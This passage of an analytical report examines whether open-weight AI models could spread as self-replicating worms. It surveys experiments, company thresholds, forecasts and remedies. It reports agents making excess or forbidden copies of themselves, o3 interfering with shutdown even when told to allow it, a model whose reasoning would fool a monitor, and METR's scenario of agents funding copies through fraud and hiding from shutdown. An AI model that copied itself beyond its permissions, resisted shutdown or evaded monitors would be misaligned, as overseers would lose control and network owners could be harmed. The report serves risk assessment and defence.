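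Each agent acted as an online service on a cluster, a group of computers whose software can start and stop copies of a program on command. In the first test, requests increased until the service slowed down, and the agent had to bring it back to normal. In the second, an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service to save resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the experiment, stresses that the instructions never asked for replication.

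But the researchers did give the agent a job for which extra copies were the obvious solution. Human administrators also start more copies of a busy service. In the second test, the researchers counted an agent as successful only if it set up a separate group of copies that the shutdown process would not reach. The agents did not have to break into anything, because they had permission to use the cluster and its software did the copying.

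Zhang and colleagues therefore focused on whether an agent made more copies than it needed. They tested 18 models, three of them both with and without a reasoning mode, and ran each test ten times on each of the resulting 21 set-ups.

| Result | Busy service | Service being shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Made at least one copy in some trial | 18 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Made too many copies in some trial | 14 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
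| Made too many copies in at least half the trials | 7 of 21 | 8 of 21 |

The claim about "over 50%" of agents holds if you count every agent that made too many copies in at least one of ten trials, but not if you count only those that did so in at least half.

A model's tendency to make too many copies of itself also seems to depend on the situation. With the busy service, Qwen2.5-72B made too many copies in every trial, while Claude Sonnet 4 always made two, which was just enough. When the service was being shut down, Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in nine trials out of ten and Qwen2.5-72B in none.

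Among the small open models tested, Qwen3-8B copied itself in eight or nine of the ten trials with the busy service, depending on whether its reasoning mode was on, but two older models of similar size never did. The Qwen3 models made too many copies somewhat less often with reasoning on, and Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 70% to 50%. In its recorded reasoning, the model checked whether its first new copy was working before it started another. That may explain the lower rate, but a difference of two trials in ten could also be chance.

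#### Were the agents protecting themselves?

Two other versions of the busy-service test are more directly relevant to self-preservation. In one, the researchers told four models not to use any of the cluster's resources, which ruled out making copies. In the other, they added that an agent would be shut down and replaced if it failed.

| Trials out of ten with at least one copy | Original test | Copying ruled out | Copying ruled out, with threat of shutdown |
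|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from o4-mini's results that a threat to a model's survival can make it disregard restrictions. But under threat, o4-mini disregarded the restriction in only one more trial out of ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the threat made no difference to the other three models. They also write that the Claude models obeyed the restriction perfectly, although their results show that Claude Sonnet 4 made copies every time.

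More worryingly, Qwen3-32B, a small open-weight model, kept copying itself in nine trials out of ten after the researchers had forbidden it to use the resources. It did so to finish its job, and the threat of shutdown had no visible effect.

Zhang and colleagues also mention a real case in which a badly configured agent kept starting new copies on its user's cluster without limit. They don't name the model. This is probably the closest thing to unprompted self-replication outside a laboratory, but the copies stayed on computers the user had given the agent.

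#### Newer evidence

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a December 2025 review of more than 30 leading systems, appears to contradict the Shanghai results. It found no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The UK government described the findings more broadly, saying that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

Both results can be right, because the Shanghai agents had a job that called for more copies, while the institute was looking for models that started copying themselves on their own initiative. The institute does not explain how thoroughly it looked. It searched 2,700 records of earlier tests for signs of models deliberately underperforming, but not for attempts at replication.

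The institute's replication scores rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 on a set of 11 simplified tasks. The leading models were best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. A program that keeps itself running on hijacked computers depends on those last two steps, so the rise overstates progress towards such a program.

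Newer studies of open models are scarce. The 2026 edition of the Shanghai laboratory's risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the test in which the service was being shut down, and again found a large gap between making copies and responding sensibly to the threat. The Toronto worm set itself up to restart without being told to, but this is weak evidence of self-preservation because it too served a goal that people had assigned.

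### Would a person start it, or the model?

Many security specialists expect criminals to start the first such outbreak. Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security, for example, assumes that some attackers are already working on AI worms. The incidents so far support this view. States and criminals have put language models into malware, used them to run intrusions and hijacked AI servers. Even in the accidental break-ins, a person had told the model to attack something. An open model's safety training would do little to stop criminals, and the UK AI Security Institute notes that a developer can't fix weaknesses in weights it has already released.

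Criminals also have a financial reason to avoid a fully autonomous worm. Kimwolf's operators needed control of their devices to profit from them, and nobody could direct a fully autonomous worm to carry out an attack for a paying customer. A criminal would probably keep a way to command the worm, which would also give the police something to seize. Someone who wanted only disruption would have less need for control. A person could also lose control of a worm without intending to. Robert Morris was a student whose experiment got out of hand, and the Toronto researchers missed a copy of their worm when they tried to stop it manually.

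The argument that a model could start copying itself without being told to rests on how developers train agents. They give a model long tasks and reward it for finishing them. A model can't finish a task if somebody switches it off, so training might teach it to avoid being switched off, even though nobody wanted that. Copying itself would be one way to avoid it. Zhang and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues (2025) suggesting that models trained with rewards may develop self-replication as an intermediate goal.

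Experiments by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish at Palisade in 2025 give the argument some support. The researchers gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in seven. The model may have been trying to finish the problems rather than to survive, but the effect on anyone trying to switch it off would be the same.

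Anthropic's investigation gives some evidence that models are not steadily becoming more prone to such behaviour. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Biased reasoning did not become more common during training, and extra training on good behaviour reduced it. However, Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

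Anthropic's pre-release tests had also failed to predict the incidents. One of its newer automatic monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as unreal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates undetected severe and pervasive misalignment in its models as "very unlikely", but lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

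These findings concern closed models, which their developer can monitor. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for further incidents. The developer of an open model could search records of its own tests, but not of what the model does on other people's computers after release. If an open model began to misbehave there, it might go undetected unless its user or a victim noticed.

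An open model also can't start anything until somebody runs it as an agent. The evidence best supports the idea that it might then begin to spread unprompted because more computers would help it do an ordinary job, which requires no wish to survive. Qwen3-32B made forbidden copies for this kind of reason, and Claude broke into strangers' systems for a similar reason. To spread over hijacked machines, a model would have to both break in and copy itself, and nobody has reported a model doing both without being told to.

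## At what level of ability does this become a realistic threat, and who says so?

There is no agreed level of ability at which this becomes a realistic threat. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would require stronger safeguards. By early 2026, all three had removed it from their main lists. But in October 2026, Anthropic researchers forecast that small open models would be able to pass a simplified replication test by the end of the year.

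| Organisation | How it has treated autonomous replication |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | a trigger for stronger safeguards (2023), then a checkpoint for more testing (2024), then absent from the list of thresholds (2026) |
| OpenAI | part of a tracked category (2023), then a research category (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | a critical capability level (2024), then no level of its own (2025) |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | a "yellow zone" risk with a proposed warning score (2025) |
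| EU code of practice | an ability that developers must consider, with no fixed level (2025) |

### How three companies changed their thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a public commitment to add safeguards as its models become more capable. Under the first version, from September 2023, a model crossed the replication threshold if it passed at least half of a list of tasks, and it passed a task by succeeding in one attempt out of ten. Anthropic would then have had to apply stricter protections, called ASL-3, against misuse of the model and theft of its weights.

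This was a low bar. A model that succeeds at each of five tasks 10% of the time would get through all five about once in 100,000 tries. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's review of company policies, objected that such a pass rate is hard to translate into danger to society. It was also unclear which tasks counted. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on LessWrong, describes a later Anthropic test with five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, and questions whether this was the threshold or only an early warning of it. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that it had replaced the original policy's placeholder tasks, and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability.

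In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a checkpoint. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and no longer thought that replication at the original level called for ASL-3. A model now reached the checkpoint if it could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would then run more tests and speed up its security work. The company was concerned about a model that earned money and spent it on running copies of itself, which does not cover a program that steals its computing power.

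Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons, none specific to replication: fixed capability levels had proved much more ambiguous than expected, governments had been slow to act, and one company could not put the strictest safeguards in place alone. Two of the four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) cover different levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, and the other two cover misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. The misalignment threshold comes closest to replication, but Anthropic expects it to apply mostly to models used inside large AI companies, where they could sabotage the training of their successors.

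For Anthropic's own models, this order of priorities makes sense. A rogue copy of Claude would have to get its weights out of a data centre and then find specialised hardware to run on, two obstacles that Air and colleagues also point out. But an open model's weights are already public, and a small model would have little trouble finding hardware that can run it.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked "model autonomy", and its highest level included surviving and replicating in the outside world with minimal human direction. In April 2025 the company moved replication to a new group of research categories, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as areas that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI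 said it was still developing ways to model and test the research categories. The *Preparedness Framework* defends the strict criteria as a way to give the most severe risks the attention they deserve.

The argument that replication is hard to measure has become weaker. Britain's AI Security Institute published RepliBench in the same month as OpenAI's update, and in 2026 three research groups measured how often models could copy themselves to other machines. It is still hard to measure how long the copies would survive on real networks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does cover loss of control, which it defines to include being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A self-copying program that nobody could stop would fit that definition.

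Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework had a critical level for a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The 2025 versions have no such level. They instead cover automated AI research and a model's ability to understand its situation and act stealthily enough to undermine human control. Even the 2024 level would not have covered a worm running on hijacked machines, because it applied only to rented hardware.

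Some researchers think replication deserves more prominence than these changes suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that replication differs from other dangerous abilities because it takes a system beyond human oversight, where it no longer helps for a company to watch its accounts or switch off its servers. That is a good reason to worry about closed models escaping, but the developer of an open model loses those controls when it releases the model, before any replication.

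### The Chinese and European approaches

The Shanghai AI Laboratory sorts risks into three zones. A developer can release a model as usual in the green zone, should add safeguards and control the release in the yellow zone, and should suspend development or release in the red zone. In July 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* put self-replication in the yellow zone. It proposed an early warning at 0.4 on the laboratory's own "Safety Score" and recommended that developers add monitoring and safeguards as their models approached that value, because abilities can improve unpredictably.

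The laboratory is one of the few bodies to propose a number, but its test mainly measures whether agents make more copies than a job requires. An agent could do badly on it without being able to break into anything.

The same report found that replication rose with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 0% for the 7B model to 40% for the 32B model and 100% for the 72B model. But a limit based on size can go out of date with the next generation of models. Qwen3-8B, about as small as the model that scored 0%, copied itself in most trials of the laboratory's later test with a busy online service.

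The preamble to the EU's AI Act mentions models making copies of themselves as a possible risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for developers of the most powerful models to assess four risks, including loss of control and cyberattacks. It lists self-replication among the abilities to consider, but leaves developers to set their own risk levels. The EU's first list of signatories, in August 2025, did not include Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai, whose Qwen, Kimi and GLM models have done best in the tests of open models.

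### METR's "rogue replication" scenario

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes a fuller, multi-step scenario involving agents that no person controls.

The scenario begins with a model outside its developer's control. This can happen if someone steals the weights, the developer publishes them, or the model copies itself out of a data centre. Then either a person deliberately releases an agent, or an agent stops following its user's instructions.

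Next, the agent needs money and processors. METR considered email fraud as one source of income. In this type of fraud, criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to divert a company's payments. The agent could spend the proceeds on processors to run more copies of itself, which could then earn more.

Finally, the copies must avoid shutdown. METR suggested that they could spread across many small, hidden groups of processors, so that authorities who found one group would not find the rest. It tentatively concluded that none of these steps was a decisive barrier, and that the number of copies could grow until they did as much work as thousands or even millions of people.

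Two years later, the first step is easier. The best open models are far stronger, and developers keep publishing more. Hijacking computers also avoids the need for money, but at a much smaller scale. Two million hijacked television boxes would provide about as much computing power as 40 H100 processors by Anthropic's estimate, and probably less. METR's larger populations would need vastly more, so a worm on household devices could be a serious nuisance without coming near METR's scenario. The last step, avoiding shutdown, remains untested.

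Citing METR, *The AI Risk Spectrum* roughly estimates that the full scenario requires the ability to complete software tasks that take a person weeks, while GPT-5 could complete tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes half the time. According to Air and colleagues, METR found in 2026 that the length of tasks that models could complete half the time was doubling roughly every four months. If that rate has held since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the best closed models would have reached about 37 hours by December 2026, or nearly one working week. They would reach two working weeks in the spring of 2027. Open models would follow some months later, and small open models would take longer.

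A hijacking program may need much less ability than that, because it skips the fraud and the renting. In Palisade's demonstration across four countries, a 27B model took less than an hour per machine. The work was quick because the researchers had chosen the machines and nobody was defending them. A model that had to find its own targets, adapt to new defences and repair its own mistakes would need to work reliably for much longer.

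The model also needs less ability if a person starts the worm. A criminal can choose the first targets, supply a few good processors and restart the worm when it fails. Air and colleagues warn that even people with few resources may soon be able to release a self-replicating agent. Jeff Watkins of NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that attackers who use AI are a more immediate worry than AI systems roaming the internet by themselves.

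### Anthropic's forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman made the most specific forecast. On 12 October 2026, they wrote that if models of up to 30 billion parameters kept improving at their historical rate, they would match GLM-5.2 on the pair's simplified tests by the end of the year. They added that small replicators carrying their own weights "may be possible soon after".

The forecast is about passing a test in which the target devices had no login, so a model could pass it in December and still be unable to spread across real devices. Some news reports made the forecast sound stronger. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year.

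Nolan reports that the researchers tracked how quickly small open models had improved and extended the trend until it reached GLM-5.2's level. The forecast implies that a model with one twenty-fifth of GLM-5.2's parameters would match it within about six and a half months of its release.

This assumes that small models keep improving at the same pace. They have done so for several years, partly because developers train them on the output of larger models, but there may be a limit to how much ability fits into 30 billion parameters. It also assumes that a model's general progress carries over to replication. There is some evidence for this, since Fudan University researchers found that models with higher scores on a general test copied themselves more often.

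A sudden improvement is also plausible. Small models mostly fail at combining the steps, so a modest gain in reliability on each step could greatly raise their success rate on the whole task. Suppose that replication takes ten steps and that errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would finish 11% of its attempts. At 90% it would finish 35%, and at 95% it would finish 60%.

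As of early December 2026, no published result appears to show a small model matching GLM-5.2 on Anthropic's tests. This is weak evidence about whether the forecast will prove right, because it has a few weeks left to run and outside researchers may not have tried. Whether small models can already replicate "end to end" depends on which parts of the job the test includes. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B broke into a machine and copied itself there in May, though the prompt named the target.

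### How far behind are open and small models?

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models can help check the forecast. The estimates differ mainly because they compare different models.

| Source | What it compares with the best closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | the best open models, on average | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | open models that fit on one gaming card | 6 to 12 months |
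| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each open model with the first public closed model to score as high on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and 93 days behind by 3 December because another 29 days had passed. The best American open model, Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Earlier flagship releases had mostly been two to six months behind, so the gap has not clearly closed or widened since 2024. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer.

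These flagship models are far too large for most hijacked machines. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and, at 4 bits per parameter, would need about 660 GB of memory, which would take nine data-centre processors. Epoch AI's estimate for gaming cards is the most useful here because it covers models of up to about 40 billion parameters.

That estimate can be combined with CAISI (2026), which found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as a model from February 2026. If small models still trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, they should match GLM-5.2 in general ability between June and December 2026, and in hacking between August 2026 and February 2027. Anthropic's date falls at the end of the first range and within the second. The two methods give similar dates, but both extend past trends, and neither involves running a new small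 model on the replication test.

Small models could well take longer on this task. Epoch AI used general benchmarks, which are mostly short questions that a developer can train a small model to answer well. Open models have trailed further on long attacks than on short tasks, and for GLM-5.2 the difference was nearly three months. A similar difference among small models would put the date in 2027.

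### Why company thresholds fit open models poorly

Developers use thresholds to decide when to add safeguards. For a closed model, these include filtering questions and answers, monitoring use, banning accounts and protecting the weights from theft. Publishing the weights removes all safeguards except those trained into the model. CAISI found GLM-5.2 more resistant to manipulation than other Chinese open models it had tested, but added that users who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however strong.

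The developer of an open model also has to judge its abilities correctly by the time of release, because the model can't be recalled afterwards. A developer who had tested the 9B model in Anthropic's installation experiment without notes from earlier agents would have underestimated it. By contrast, Anthropic could tighten the safeguards on its own models the same day it found a new danger. Under its 2025 policy, it considered a full new assessment whenever six months' worth of improvements in using its models had accumulated, since better methods can bring out abilities that earlier tests missed.

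Before OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models in August 2025, it trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that the result still did not reach its "high" threshold. This is a better test for an open model than checking whether it refuses requests, because it imitates what a determined user could do. But the test did not cover replication, which OpenAI had moved to its research categories four months before the release. It also can't cover everything that people will later build around a model.

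Laws that cover models based on the computing power used in training could miss small ones. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a 27B model trained on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba reported for Qwen3, would need about 5.8 × 10^24. That is just over half of the European threshold and about a seventeenth of the Californian one. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but someone would first have to show that it was dangerous.

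These limits reflect a reasonable belief that the largest models are the most dangerous. Replication is an exception, because a smaller model can run on more machines. The most worrying model here is the smallest one that can replicate itself, and it may come out months after a larger model has gone through a developer's safety tests.

Competition between developers weakens thresholds further. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, arguing that if careful companies paused, the least careful would set the pace. This argument is especially strong for open models, because one release makes an ability available to everyone.

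### Proposed remedies

Moonshot tried to remove Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before release by taking cyberattack material out of its training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. But the model it replaced had scored only 33%, so the filtered model was still much better at hacking.

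Filtering training data has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because removing a model's safety training can't restore knowledge it never had. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text about biological threats from the training data of models with about 7 billion parameters. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on such text, but they could use the missing information when it was in their prompt.

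That weakness in filtering matters more for hacking. The Toronto worm could use flaws newer than its model's training because its harness supplied published information about them. Much of the skill also comes from general programming, which no developer wants to remove. Filtering would also do little to stop a model from moving files, installing software and fixing errors, the ordinary administration that makes up the other half of the task. The newer models in Palisade's experiment had improved most at this administrative work.

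Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, suggests using worm experiments like Toronto's to test open models. Clark put the chance of a complete attack at about 37%, which is high enough to be concerning but still leaves room to measure progress. Such a test would match the danger more closely than a general score for hacking or autonomy. It would be most informative if the testers also trained the model to attack, as OpenAI did, and ran it on the kind of hardware a worm would find. A government or company would still have to decide what success rate should stop a release, and nobody has proposed one.

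Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto study, opposes restricting open models. He argues that researchers need them to build defences and should have better access to advanced AI. Restrictions in one country would also have limited effect when the strongest open models come from another, and they could not withdraw models already in circulation, such as Qwen3.6-27B. They could still slow the arrival of more capable small models, which would give defenders time.

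Other proposals focus on the machines and networks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports Anthropic's suggestion that internet providers look for large transfers between devices that don't normally communicate, and quarantine the affected customers. An advantage of this approach is that it applies to any model, whoever released it. It would be less effective if each device downloaded the model's weights from a public library, because that would look like an ordinary download, although television boxes don't usually make such downloads.

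Import AI also raises the possibility of releasing defensive agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells. Something similar happened in 2003, when somebody released Welchia, a worm that entered Windows computers, deleted the Blaster worm and installed Microsoft's patch. It generated so much traffic that it disrupted the networks it was supposed to protect. A defensive agent would also have to enter other people's computers without permission, which is illegal in many countries, and could make the same kinds of mistakes as the models it was targeting. Owners and internet providers could avoid the legal problem by running such agents only on their own networks.
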